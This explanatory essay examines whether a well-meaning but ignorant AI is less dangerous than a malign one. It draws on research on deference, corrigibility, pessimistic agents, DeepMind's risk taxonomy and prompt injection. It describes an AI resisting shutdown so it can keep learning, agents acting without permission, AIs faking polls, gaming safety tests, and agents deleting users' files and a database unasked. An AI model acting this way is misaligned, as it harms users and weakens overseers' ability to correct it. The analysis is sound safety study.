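Learning could make a benevolent AI less ignorant, but it would also remove the AI's reason to listen to its user. This is the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's response to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which favours assistance games as a route to safe AI.

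1. The AI defers because the user's decision tells it something about what the user wants.
2. The AI can also learn this in other ways, such as by watching what the user does. The more it has learned, the less the user's decision adds.
3. Once the AI has learned everything it thinks it can, it averages over whatever doubts remain and pursues the result. From then on it behaves like an AI with a fixed goal.
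4. An AI that can foresee this may resist being switched off even earlier, so that it can finish learning and then act.

Suppose an AI thinks people have one of three goals, each equally likely. If it picks one now, the result is worth 12 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, an average of 4. If it lets people switch it off and pursue their goal themselves, the result is worth 6. With only these two options, it accepts being switched off. But if it can study people before acting, it expects a result worth 11, after allowing for the time this takes. It now prefers to stay on, although it is as unsure as before about what people want.

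If the real goal is one of the three the AI is considering, it is right to stay on, and people get 11 instead of 6. If the real goal is a fourth that it never considered, it will settle on whichever of the three best fits the evidence and pursue it with confidence, and people may get nothing. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. That AI is trying to satisfy human preferences and is uncertain about them, but it doesn't question whether people want the paperclips at all.

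So the objection depends on the AI's starting beliefs. Defenders of assistance games can say that a fully informed AI has no need to defer, and that designers should make sure the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Critics can answer that designers wanted deference because they didn't trust themselves to do that. The critics' argument seems stronger to me, at least against using uncertainty as a safeguard, because the safeguard fails in just the cases where the designers made a mistake.

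The folder example shows why it is hard to detect that an agent is missing something. Two agents each watch their user for a year, conclude that the risk for a certain kind of folder is 1%, and stop asking. One has learned correctly, and its user is spared pointless questions. The other never considered something its user cares about, and for that user the risk is still 10%. Both agents have the same aim and the same estimate, and they behave identically.

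Designers can't easily prevent this by making the AI believe it will always be uncertain about what its user wants. The AI has no reason to defer to people if their words and actions reveal nothing about what they want, but it can eventually learn whatever they do reveal. To stay uncertain, it would have to keep believing that its whole method of interpreting people might be wrong, even after considering all the evidence.

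A wrong starting belief can be harmful even if the AI listens to people. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an AI that serves an operator who wants one of three things. If the AI leaves the operator alone and does as they ask, it scores 2/3. It can score slightly more by influencing the operator in a way that distorts what they say and then correcting for the distortion, but only if it is right about how the distortion works. If it is wrong, it scores −2/3 on average, and it would have been better to switch it off.

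### When the AI has seen something the user hasn't

Garber and colleagues study games in which the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. They show that the AI can have a reason not to defer even if its probabilities are accurate and its user is perfectly rational.

Their main example is another case of file deletion. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only the user knows which. The AI has obtained some code for deleting the files. The code is either a legacy type, made for version 1.0, or a modern type, made for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

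| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. The AI can run the code at once, drop the idea, or wait for the user to approve or refuse.

Suppose it always waits. A user with version 1.0 doesn't know which code the AI has, and approving would be worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so the user refuses. A user with version 2.0 approves, because (−1 + 5)/2 = 2. The average over the four combinations is

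(0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1

The AI does better if it runs legacy code immediately and waits only when it has modern code. Users with version 1.0 still refuse, and users with version 2.0 still approve, which gives

(3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4

This is the best the two can do without talking. The AI runs legacy code without permission because at worst it fails harmlessly, while a cautious user with version 1.0 would refuse good code. An AI that never consulted the user would average only 1/2, so the user's knowledge is still valuable.

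The AI could tell the user which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, it loses nothing by always waiting. In this example, the average would rise to 2. But real agents often observe too much to pass on, and users don't want to read all of it whenever the AI asks a question. Garber and colleagues also find that when the AI can send only a limited number of messages, raising that limit can sometimes make it wait less.

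Giving the user more information can also reduce deference. In a variant of the example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always wait. The user approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average of 1. If the user can see the whole number, the AI does best by running type A without asking and waiting with type B, for an average of 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always waited.

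This happens because the better-informed user starts approving code on version 1.1, where type B is worth +3. Previously, waiting with type A avoided the −2 on version 1.1. Now the user would approve it there, so waiting only stops type A from running on version 1.0, where it would have been worth +1.

Making the AI less informed can also make it act without asking more often. Garber and colleagues imagine an AI that can fix all the bugs in a programmer's code but sometimes adds new ones. Its help is always worth having for a novice. For an expert, it is worth −4 if the code has few bugs, −1 if it has some and +2 if it has many. An AI that can tell these three cases apart asks first when there are few or some bugs and acts when there are many. An AI that can't distinguish "some" from "many" asks first only when there are few, so it acts without asking in two thirds of cases instead of one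 third and sometimes interferes with an expert's work when it shouldn't.

In all these examples the AI acts without permission because that is best for the user. Garber and colleagues argue that this is still a concern because the payoffs in such a model may not capture everything people care about. The AI also has to be right about the odds. Running legacy code without asking benefits users on average only if more than a quarter of them have version 1.0. If the AI thinks that half of them do and the real figure is a tenth, running it loses 0.6 on average. The user again could not tell an AI with a good reason to act alone from one with a bad estimate.

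The examples are small and chosen to prove a point. They assume a single round, a rational human and no penalty for asking questions, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations arise in practice. But the examples do show that keeping users informed, or keeping AI systems ignorant, does not always make the systems more deferential.

### Making obedience a separate requirement

If an AI's concern for its user doesn't reliably make it defer, designers can also require deference. Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability as a combination of three conditions. They measure the human's utility relative to a neutral level of 0.

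- **Obedience.** The AI shuts down whenever the human asks, along with any other programs it has started. A chatbot that closes its window on request and then opens another has not obeyed.
- **Vigilance.** The human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the AI continue would be worse than stopping it. The AI must not undermine this, for example by deceiving the human.
- **Caution.** Shutting the AI down leaves the human with an expected utility of at least 0. This prevents the AI from making itself so indispensable that nobody dares to stop it.

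An AI that satisfies all three benefits the human on average, or at least does no harm. To see why, consider what the human might know when deciding whether to stop it. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the AI to stop and it obeys, so the result is the same as stopping. If continuing would be at least as good as stopping, then the result is at least as good as stopping too, even if an overcautious human stops the AI anyway. Averaging over everything the human might know gives

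E[U] ≥ E[U if the AI shuts down] ≥ 0

where the last step is the caution condition.

The proof doesn't depend on what the AI believes, so it covers an overconfident AI as well as a well-informed one. Suppose the disk agent deletes the folder before the user can object. Obedience doesn't help, because stopping the agent afterwards won't bring the folder back. But on the disk where one folder in five holds needed work, the user's expected utility after such a shutdown is −4, so the agent violates the caution condition. On the original disk, the expected utility is +3, so the same behaviour satisfies the condition, although asking would have been worth 8. The conditions rule out harm on average, but a user can still be unlucky or miss out on a much better outcome.

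An AI that waits to be told to stop needs constant supervision, since the human has to be vigilant in every situation that can arise. Carey and Everitt also consider an AI that stops when it should without waiting for a request. This needs less supervision, but it relies on the AI's idea of what the human wants, and the human may lose control if they change their mind.

A bigger difficulty is that the definitions of vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility. If designers could write that down, the AI could maximise it and would hardly need instructions. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or penalising large or irreversible effects. Whether these approximations are close enough is an open question. Even the full conditions allow some manipulation. An AI could manipulate people into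 giving it more computing power while curing cancer, provided the overall result was still good.

### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes building the priority of deference into the AI's own goals. The AI has five of them, in order of importance:

1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
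4. Avoid effects that remove future options.
5. Do the task well.

Each goal has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to wait. Suppose the disk task is worth between −60 and 60 to the user. If deference has a weight of 250 and the task a weight of 1, waiting scores +250 and acting alone scores −250. The overconfident agent still estimates that deleting is better for the user by 0.4, but that difference is now too small to change what it does.

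Nayebi's agent has to wait for approval before acting, while Benavoli and colleagues' agent only has to stop when told. Nayebi also shows that the agent keeps waiting no matter how the relevant information is divided between the human and the AI, which avoids the odd effects that Garber and colleagues found.

An agent built like this asks even when asking is pointless. In the first file-deletion example, always waiting gives the user 1 when 7/4 was possible, unless the AI can tell the user what kind of code it has. A real agent may take thousands of small steps in an hour, and users who have to approve each one will probably stop reading the requests.

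That would undo much of the benefit. Nayebi proves that an agent can be fully open to correction and shutdown and still do harm on average. On the disk where one folder in five holds needed work, a user who approves every request averages −4 per folder, before counting the trouble of clicking. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution as Carey and Everitt define them.

Developers would also have to train the five goals into the system, and training is imperfect. Nayebi proves that in the single-step version, the chance of a violation grows at most in proportion to the errors in training and planning. The guarantee of benefit becomes much weaker over many steps, because it requires the task's worst expected result to be at least as good as the best that a single step can offer. Few real tasks would meet that condition. Nayebi lists other unsolved problems, including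 how to measure honesty and side effects in agents that work for hours with many tools.

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, instead change how the AI makes decisions under uncertainty. Their agent assigns probabilities to a large set of world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions, and updates these probabilities as it learns. At any time, it can let a mentor, who may be human, choose an action.

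The agent collects its models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 95%. It scores each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts, and prefers the plan with the highest score. Rewards range from 0 to 1. If every plan scores 0, the agent hands the decision to the mentor. It also does so when it estimates, partly at random, that the mentor would do much better.

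The disk example shows how much the chosen share matters. An agent that correctly puts the risk at 10% can't reach a 95% share with the hypothesis "junk" alone, so it has to include "needed work". In the worst case, deleting the folder then means losing the work, so the agent won't delete it on its own. The overconfident agent reaches 99% with "junk" alone, so it ignores the other hypothesis and deletes. It would hold back only if the share were set above 99%. For Kosoy's Alpha, which was almost certain that it was living in a simulation, the share would have to be above 99.9999%.

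Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns dangers that nobody has described to the agent. For any event that has never happened, such as the deletion of a live database, a rich enough set of models includes a copy of the true model changed so that all rewards are 0 once the event happens. The two models make the same predictions until then, so nothing the agent has seen can change the copy's probability relative to the true model. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the copy stays among the models it consults, and any plan that causes the event has a worst case of 0. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

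The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time without the mentor is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where β is the degree of pessimism, w is the probability the agent gives the true model at the start, and c is the probability of the gloomy copy relative to the true model. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, an agent with β = 99.99% has at most a 10% chance of causing the event, and one with β = 99.999% has at most a 1% chance. At β = 99% the formula gives 10, which is no guarantee at all. Letting the mentor make the decisions for a while at the start helps, since the agent can then begin with a higher probability for the true model.

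Of these proposals, this one addresses unawareness most directly, because neither the designers nor the agent needs to know that the event is bad. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. It can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor flips a coin to choose between an act worth 1 and an act worth 1/2, the agent learns to choose the better act more than half the time.

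But the agent is a mathematical ideal. A set of models rich enough for the safety result is far too large to compute with, and Cohen and Hutter offer no practical version of the agent for a powerful AI. They can't say how long the agent takes to match its mentor. The set has to include the true model, and the mentor has to be trustworthy, because nothing stops the mentor from causing the disaster. Too much pessimism can also make an agent useless. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which an agent that always assumed the worst did more harm than good.

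The protection also covers only unprecedented events. If the mentor once deletes a live database by accident and rewards don't drop to 0, the agent can rule out the pessimistic model that predicted they would, which had kept it away from databases.

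## Whether ignorance is less dangerous than malice

Cohen and Hutter's agent is only a mathematical ideal, so AI companies have to decide how to divide practical safety work between well-meaning mistakes and AI that works against people. In 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, and deliberately left out mistakes. They judged severe harm to be much less likely from mistakes than from hostile people or hostile AI.

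### Four areas of risk

The plan divides the ways AI can do harm into four areas, according to what drives them.

| Area | What happens | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it | The real world is complicated |
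| Structural risks | People, organisations and AI systems interact in a harmful way, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture |

An AI that burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance has made a mistake. If it knew about the maintenance and overloaded the line against its developer's wishes, that would be misalignment. If a saboteur told it to overload the line, that would be misuse. And if competing power companies all let their AI systems trim safety margins until the whole region lost power, the risk would be structural. The power fails in all four cases, but the categories are meant to separate harms that need different remedies.

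Samuel Albanie, who co-wrote the plan, told Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that the areas overlap and do not cover every risk. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it escape, which would also be misuse. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger thezvi describes the division as a taxonomy of fault and points out that it omits cases where an AI correctly does what its user intended but the user is mistaken, such as when a user orders a folder deleted after forgetting what is in it.

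Shah and colleagues define severe harm as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A wiped home directory is much less serious than that, so their ranking could hold even if mistakes cause most of the everyday damage AI does.

### What counts as knowing

Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the AI knows. They count a harmful output as misaligned if it has an intrinsic cause that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic cause is one that the AI could in principle predict, so it must be present in the AI or in the process that trained it. Even if the AI can't put something into words, it counts as knowing it if researchers could detect that knowledge with a probe, a small program that reads the AI's internal activity. An extrinsic cause lies in the AI's surroundings. If an AI jokes about death to someone who is at a funeral but hasn't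 mentioned it, the joke is a mistake.

This broad sense of knowing covers some sincere errors. Suppose developers train an AI to trade shares, rewarding it for profits and penalising it when they catch it trading on inside information. The training may favour an AI that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent step. Shah and colleagues class this AI as misaligned because its training caused the false belief.

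Another condition limits mistakes to a short sequence of outputs. Harm that builds up over a long period counts as structural under this definition, partly because people would in principle have plenty of time to respond.

Benevolent but ignorant systems therefore fall into several areas. Here is how the definitions seem to apply to some of them.

| System | Source of the error | Likely area |
|---|---|---|
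| A disk agent that correctly estimates a 10% risk and is unlucky | What happened to be in the folder | Mistake |
| An AI that designs a chemical with destructive properties it had no way to foresee | Unknown chemistry | Mistake |
| A disk agent that estimates a 1% risk because its training included too few valuable folders | Training data | Misalignment |
| Carey's AI, which has a reversed sign in its formula | Programming error | Misalignment |
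| Kosoy's Alpha, which wrongly concludes that it is in a simulation | Starting beliefs | Misalignment |
| An adviser that narrows its user's tastes over thousands of suggestions | Slow accumulation of small influences | Structural, if it fits anywhere |

The chemical example comes from Shah and colleagues, who compare the chemical to ice-nine, a fictional substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes any water it touches.

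So ranking mistakes below misalignment is not the same as ranking ignorance below malice. Known ignorance usually leads to mistakes in this sense, but unrecognised ignorance often counts as misalignment because something in the AI or its training made it overconfident. Several of the most worrying cases of benevolent ignorance, including Alpha, therefore fall in the area that Google DeepMind treats as urgent.

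The boundary is also blurry. Shah and colleagues' present-day example of a mistake is an AI that took a sarcastic suggestion seriously and advised people to add glue to pizza so the cheese would stick. Nobody had hidden anything from that AI, and a more capable one would have recognised the joke. The weakness was in the AI itself, just as the false belief was in the share-trading AI. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of information or capability, but a lack of capability is hard to describe as part of an AI's surroundings.

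Other definitions leave out knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. People who disagree about whether misalignment is the greater danger may therefore be comparing different sets of failures.

### Faults without an adversary

One reason to think ignorance is less dangerous than malice is that an ignorant AI isn't trying to cause harm. It doesn't look for gaps in its safeguards or behave better when it recognises a test, so ordinary safety engineering should work about as well on its mistakes as it does on people's.

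Some arithmetic shows how much difference this makes to testing. Suppose an agent makes a certain harmful mistake in one task out of 200. If developers give it 1,000 realistic test tasks, the chance that they see the mistake at least once is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Suppose a malign AI does the same harm equally often in real use, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in them. It would do the harm in one test out of 20,000, so 1,000 tests would have only about a 5% chance of exposing it.

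thezvi accepts part of this argument. When there is no intelligent opponent, people can use their own intelligence and the AI's to fix mistakes as they would any other problem. The obvious response to an AI's mistakes is therefore that they are a "Skill Issue" and that developers are already working on it. But thezvi doubts that it is that simple, expects increasingly important mistakes for a long time, and thinks somebody needs a plan for them.

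Those 1,000 tests can reveal a mistake only if they include the conditions that cause it. If developers test a disk agent on home laptops and a customer then runs it on a company server, even a million successful tests may not show how it treats the server's databases.

An agent that optimises can also make a rare error common. Suppose it scores 1,000 folders by how much the user would gain from deleting them, and badly overrates ten. A tester who checks 50 folders at random has about a 60% chance of missing all ten. The agent then deletes the 20 highest-scoring folders. If all ten overrated folders are among them, half its deletions are errors, even though only 1% of its scores were wrong.

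*training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that an adversarial situation can arise without ill will. Suppose developers rely on a false security assumption. A sufficiently capable AI can discover that it is false, and training pushes the AI to act on the truth, while the developers need it to act as though the assumption were true. The developers would then be better off with a less powerful learner. The argument is about superintelligent AI, so it has little bearing on a weak assistant, but it suggests that the absence of malice offers less protection as systems improve.

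Developers can deal with untested conditions by deploying a system in stages. They start where errors do little harm, fix what goes wrong, and move on to riskier settings, as companies have done with self-driving cars. This works as long as people can recover from each failure and the early stages are similar enough to the later ones to expose the same faults.

Shah and colleagues accept that some mistakes cause irreversible harm, leaving no chance to learn from them. They say severe harm from mistakes is most plausible in scientific research and military use. In research, an AI could develop a dangerous technology without realising it. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. If scientists hadn't already warned about the risks, an AI might have created such organisms without understanding the danger. In military use, the stakes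 are extreme, and competition may push people to deploy a system despite the risks.

The research exception could be large, because Shah and colleagues list faster scientific discovery among the main benefits they expect from advanced AI. They also say that waiting to observe risks before responding is not good enough for severe harm. Staged deployment relies on observing failures, so it offers the least protection against the severe harms their plan is meant to address.

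Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophe requires no hostility from the machine, but also that evidence for one step of a disaster is not evidence for the rest. For one error to become a catastrophe, the harm has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and for the worst outcomes they also have to fail to recover. Anyone who claims that an honest mistake could lead from a burnt-out transmission line to the collapse of civilisation has to explain each step.

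### The record of human mistakes

Shah and colleagues support their ranking with experience. People make mistakes constantly, yet standard safety practices have made it extremely unlikely that those mistakes cause severe harm. They admit this is partly because their threshold for severe harm is so high.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) challenges a similar claim in another Google DeepMind document, that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. The document is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It relied partly on this claim to argue that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers found two counterexamples to the claim.

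Mistakes can cause large losses without malice or stealth when the people making them have access to a powerful system and the usual controls fail. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

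How strongly these cases count against Shah and colleagues' claim about human mistakes depends on the threshold for severe harm. Barrett and colleagues set theirs at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. CrowdStrike's update and each of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes meet that threshold, but Knight Capital's error does not. None of these events significantly harmed humanity as a whole, so they don't contradict the claim at the level Shah and colleagues had in mind. But the claim is little reassurance to anyone who also wants to prevent billion-dollar accidents and plane crashes.

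AI mistakes may also be worse than human ones. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale than employees, and can produce more work than people can review. Reviewers get tired of alerts and come to trust the machine too much. Copies of a model are also likely to share its faults.

Shared faults matter even when the average harm stays the same. Suppose 1,000 organisations each use an AI agent that has a 1% chance of destroying their records this year. If the errors are independent, about ten organisations will lose their records, and more than 30 losses would be extremely unlikely. If the agents share a blind spot that a single event would trigger in all of them, there is a 99% chance that no organisation loses its records and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is still ten, but a society that can easily help ten organisations recover may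 not be able to help 1,000 at once.

One advantage of shared faults is that developers who find a fault in one copy can correct it in all of them, whereas human employees have to learn the same lesson one at a time. This helps only if someone finds the fault before it has done its damage everywhere, so fast systems need limits on how much they can do before somebody checks their work.

Shah and colleagues' conclusion also depends on developers continuing to apply good safety engineering to AI, since a risk that ordinary engineering could control is still dangerous if nobody is responsible for controlling it. Barrett and colleagues consider AI safety practices immature compared with those of other safety-critical industries. They note that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, does not cover mistakes. They had only limited contact with the company,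 so it may have done analyses they didn't see.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives mistakes more weight. It includes a safety case for an AI agent that writes product code for a company called RobotCorp. The chance of harm without human malice must stay below 1 in 20,000. The safety case splits this equally between mistakes and scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that the developers don't want, so each is allowed 1 in 40,000. These are limits rather than estimates, so the two dangers may not be equally likely. But if the real risk from mistakes were 1 in 10,000, the agent would exceed the overall limit even if it could never scheme. The project leaves mistakes to a separate safety case, so even a perfect argument about scheming would not show that the agent is safe.

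### Faults that the AI does not hide

Dragan gives another reason to worry less about an AI that doesn't know it is wrong. An AI that pursues a goal it knows people don't want has to hide what it is doing and keep them from stopping it. An AI that believes people want its goal has no reason to hide anything, so they will have many chances to correct it.

Dragan's example is an AI that learns to get as many code changes accepted as possible, although its developers only want good ones. If it doesn't know that they would object, it openly submits a flood of unnecessary changes. If it does know, it might plant a security hole that later lets it add changes without review.

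Openness limits the damage from a repeated error. Suppose an agent deletes one folder of needed work a day. If it lists every deletion and the user reads the list after two days, the user loses two folders, compared with 56 if the agent hides the deletions for eight weeks.

Dragan's argument assumes that developers have taught the AI to ask for oversight before consequential decisions. But an AI that is unaware of its ignorance may not realise that a decision is consequential. The disk agent that estimates the risk at 1% will report the deletion honestly, but only after the folder is gone, which is too late if losing it is enough to ruin the user's business.

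People may also fail to notice an error that is in plain view. *anti slop interventions*, a LessWrong discussion about plausible but poor work from AI, quotes John Wentworth's scenario in which a laboratory adopts a false solution to the alignment of superintelligent AI, speeds up its AI's self-improvement, and then discovers the error too late. The AI doesn't need to hide anything in this scenario, because the people checking its work make the same mistake. One participant replies that more powerful AI, if aligned, would help people make fewer mistakes. That may be true in the long run, but a laboratory still has to judge the work of the AI it has now.

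An AI that means well can still have a reason to hide things. Shah and colleagues imagine one that helps plan a city and decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It knows that most people would dislike this but believes they would agree if they knew better, so it fakes opinion polls and hides complaints. Shah and colleagues class it as misaligned, and by the time it fakes the polls, it is knowingly acting against what people want. But it may have started from an honest error about what they would want after more thought. Dragan's argument applies to an AI that thinks people already agree with it, but not to one that thinks they are wrong.

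### Well-meaning agents that somebody deceives

An attacker can exploit an AI's ignorance even if the AI has no malice of its own. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something an AI will read, such as a web page or an email, and the AI follows them as if they came from its user. Computer security specialists have an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that is tricked into misusing its legitimate powers by someone who lacks them. The deceived AI may still be trying to help its user, but it is wrong about who is giving the orders or what the situation is.

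Deception can defeat an agent whose probabilities are accurate in ordinary conditions. Suppose 1% of folders labelled "temporary" hold needed work. With the costs used earlier, the disk agent asks about a folder only if it estimates the risk at above about 1.7%, so it deletes temporary folders without asking. An attacker who wants to destroy a particular folder can relabel it "temporary". The agent still estimates the risk at 1%, although the attacker has made it 100%. Tests on ordinary folders wouldn't reveal the problem, because nobody mislabelled those folders on purpose.

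FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that all machine-learning systems at the time were vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In these attacks, somebody designs an input to make a system fail.

Such cases don't fit well into the four areas. Shah and colleagues discuss prompt injection as a way for users to get around a model's safety training, which makes it a form of misuse. But when an outsider deceives an innocent user's AI, the user hasn't misused anything and the AI doesn't know it is doing harm. The result is by definition a mistake, even though an adversary caused it and mistakes are supposed to involve no adversary.

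Shah and colleagues reply that where people expect adversaries, they build defences against deliberate attack, which should also stop accidents. A bank that limits the size of payments to stop thieves also limits the damage from a typing error. This is convincing for banks, but somebody who lets an agent tidy a home computer may not have thought about attackers.

The deceiver could also be another AI. Filan asked Albanie about a misaligned AI that misuses a second AI by getting dangerous information from it. Albanie said that people were thinking a lot about such cases but that the plan left them out. thezvi would class one AI causing another to make mistakes as a structural risk, which the plan also leaves out. A malign AI may therefore be more dangerous when there are ignorant but well-meaning systems around it.

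### Safeguards against ignorance and malice

The most direct remedy for ignorance is to make the AI more capable and better informed, but capability alone can't supply facts that never reach the system. Shah and colleagues note that medical staff often pass on important information by talking to each other. An AI that sees only the digital records may make a poor decision however capable it is. Important information can also go missing when a system splits a large task among many copies of itself. The copy that handles a small part may not know the purpose of the whole, and the copy that combines the results may not know about problems in the parts. Shah and colleagues compare this to the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, which happened after senior managers did not take engineers' concerns seriously enough.

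Safeguards against mistakes include staged deployment, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, and shields, which check that an action is safe before the system takes it. One AI that controlled data centre cooling had a shield that kept conditions within safe limits. Governments can limit the stakes by banning AI from some decisions, and the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

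Shah and colleagues propose two defences against misaligned AI. Developers first try to train an aligned model using amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge another AI's work. In case that fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

| Safeguard | Against an ignorant AI | Against a malign AI |
|---|---|---|
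| More knowledge and capability | Removes the cause of many errors | May make the AI more dangerous |
| Staged deployment | Reveals faults while the stakes are low | May fail if the AI behaves well until the stakes are high |
| Checks on actions | Stop errors that the checker can recognise | The AI may look for actions that the checker will miss |
| Limits on stakes | Limit the loss | Limit the loss if the AI can't get around them |
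| Access to the AI's reasons | Doesn't help if the AI has no idea of the danger | Can reveal a hidden aim |
| Monitoring and restricted access | Limit the damage and help people notice it | Provide the main defence if training fails |

The difference is clearest when overseers examine the AI's reasons. Shah and colleagues' ideal is for overseers to learn everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output. If an AI knows its plan has harmful side effects, overseers could then find out. But if it designs something like ice-nine without realising what it would do, they could read its reasoning perfectly and learn nothing about the danger. A company that relied only on this kind of oversight would be almost unprotected against honest mistakes.

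Checks on an AI's actions need some independence from that AI. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of harmful mistakes. If their misses are independent, only 1% of the mistakes get past both, but if the checkers are copies of one model with the same false belief, 10% do. A malign AI could get even more harmful actions through by searching for ones that neither checker will recognise. An ignorant AI won't search for them, but it may have learned the same false belief as the checkers from the same data.

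### When one fix worsens the other problem

Jha and colleagues argue, in discussing hallucinations, that making an AI more competent can also strengthen a malign system. They have the same worry about situational awareness, an AI's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. An agent that knows it is working on a real company's computers, rather than in a practice environment, is less likely to wreck them by accident. But a malign agent with the same knowledge can tell when people are testing it, and either behave well or deliberately do badly so that they underestimate its abilities. Barrett and colleagues add that situational awareness makes products more useful, so developers will work to increase it anyway.

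Whether an improvement is worth making depends partly on how likely the system is to be malign. Let m be that probability. Suppose that better knowledge prevents an average loss of 5 if the AI is benevolent, but adds an average loss of 10,000 if it is malign. The improvement is worthwhile when

(1 − m) × 5 > m × 10,000

which means that m must be below about 1 in 2,000. If the added loss were only 100, the limit would be about 1 in 21. People who disagree about whether to cure an AI's ignorance may therefore agree about how much harm ignorance does, and disagree about how likely malice is or how much damage a malign AI could do.

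Nobody seems to have good figures for this trade-off yet. Jha and colleagues suggest measuring how often work that reduces hallucinations also improves abilities useful for scheming, and whether models with more situational awareness are better at deliberately failing safety tests.

Precautions against malice can also cause ignorance. Developers can limit what each copy of a model sees, so that it has less to exploit. But a disk agent that can't look inside folders, in case it steals their contents, has to guess which ones are junk. thezvi discusses another example from Google DeepMind's plan. AI models learn from text that predicts AI will be hard to align, and this may encourage them to behave as predicted. Developers could remove such text from the training data, but the model might then be worse at helping with alignment research. thezvi adds that a clever enough AI could notice that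 the text is missing, and that a model may need to know about the predicted failures to help avoid them.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a related dilemma for very capable AI. A misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe without anyone misusing it, but an AI that reliably pursues human goals will also pursue them for a person who wants to do harm. Prompt injection poses a similar problem on a smaller scale, because the more readily an agent follows what look like its user's instructions, the more useful it is to an attacker who can imitate them.

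Some safeguards work against both ignorance and malice. Jha and colleagues mention independent evaluations and some kinds of training-data filtering, though they doubt that the overlap is broad. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that the same tendencies do more harm when people entrust AI with more important systems, so limiting what an agent can damage also helps in both cases. A recycle bin that keeps deleted folders for a month would protect the user from both the ignorant disk agent and the malign one, as long as neither can empty it.

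## Harm without apparent malice in current AI agents

In the summer of 2026, users of OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reported deletions they hadn't asked for. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) lists several. Matt Shumer, who runs the software company OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on a Mac during a cleanup task. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database, which holds a product's live data, after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked. In every reported case, the user had chosen full-access mode, which removes the sandbox that keeps an agent's commands away from the rest of the computer.

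Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described one cause as an honest mistake. He said that in full-access mode, Sol tries to point HOME, the setting that tells programs where a user's files are, to a temporary folder, but ends up deleting the real home directory. If that is right, the agent was tidying up and was wrong about what it was deleting, much like the disk agent. But the explanation comes from the company that made the model, and it doesn't obviously cover Lemos's database, because nobody had asked for those tests.

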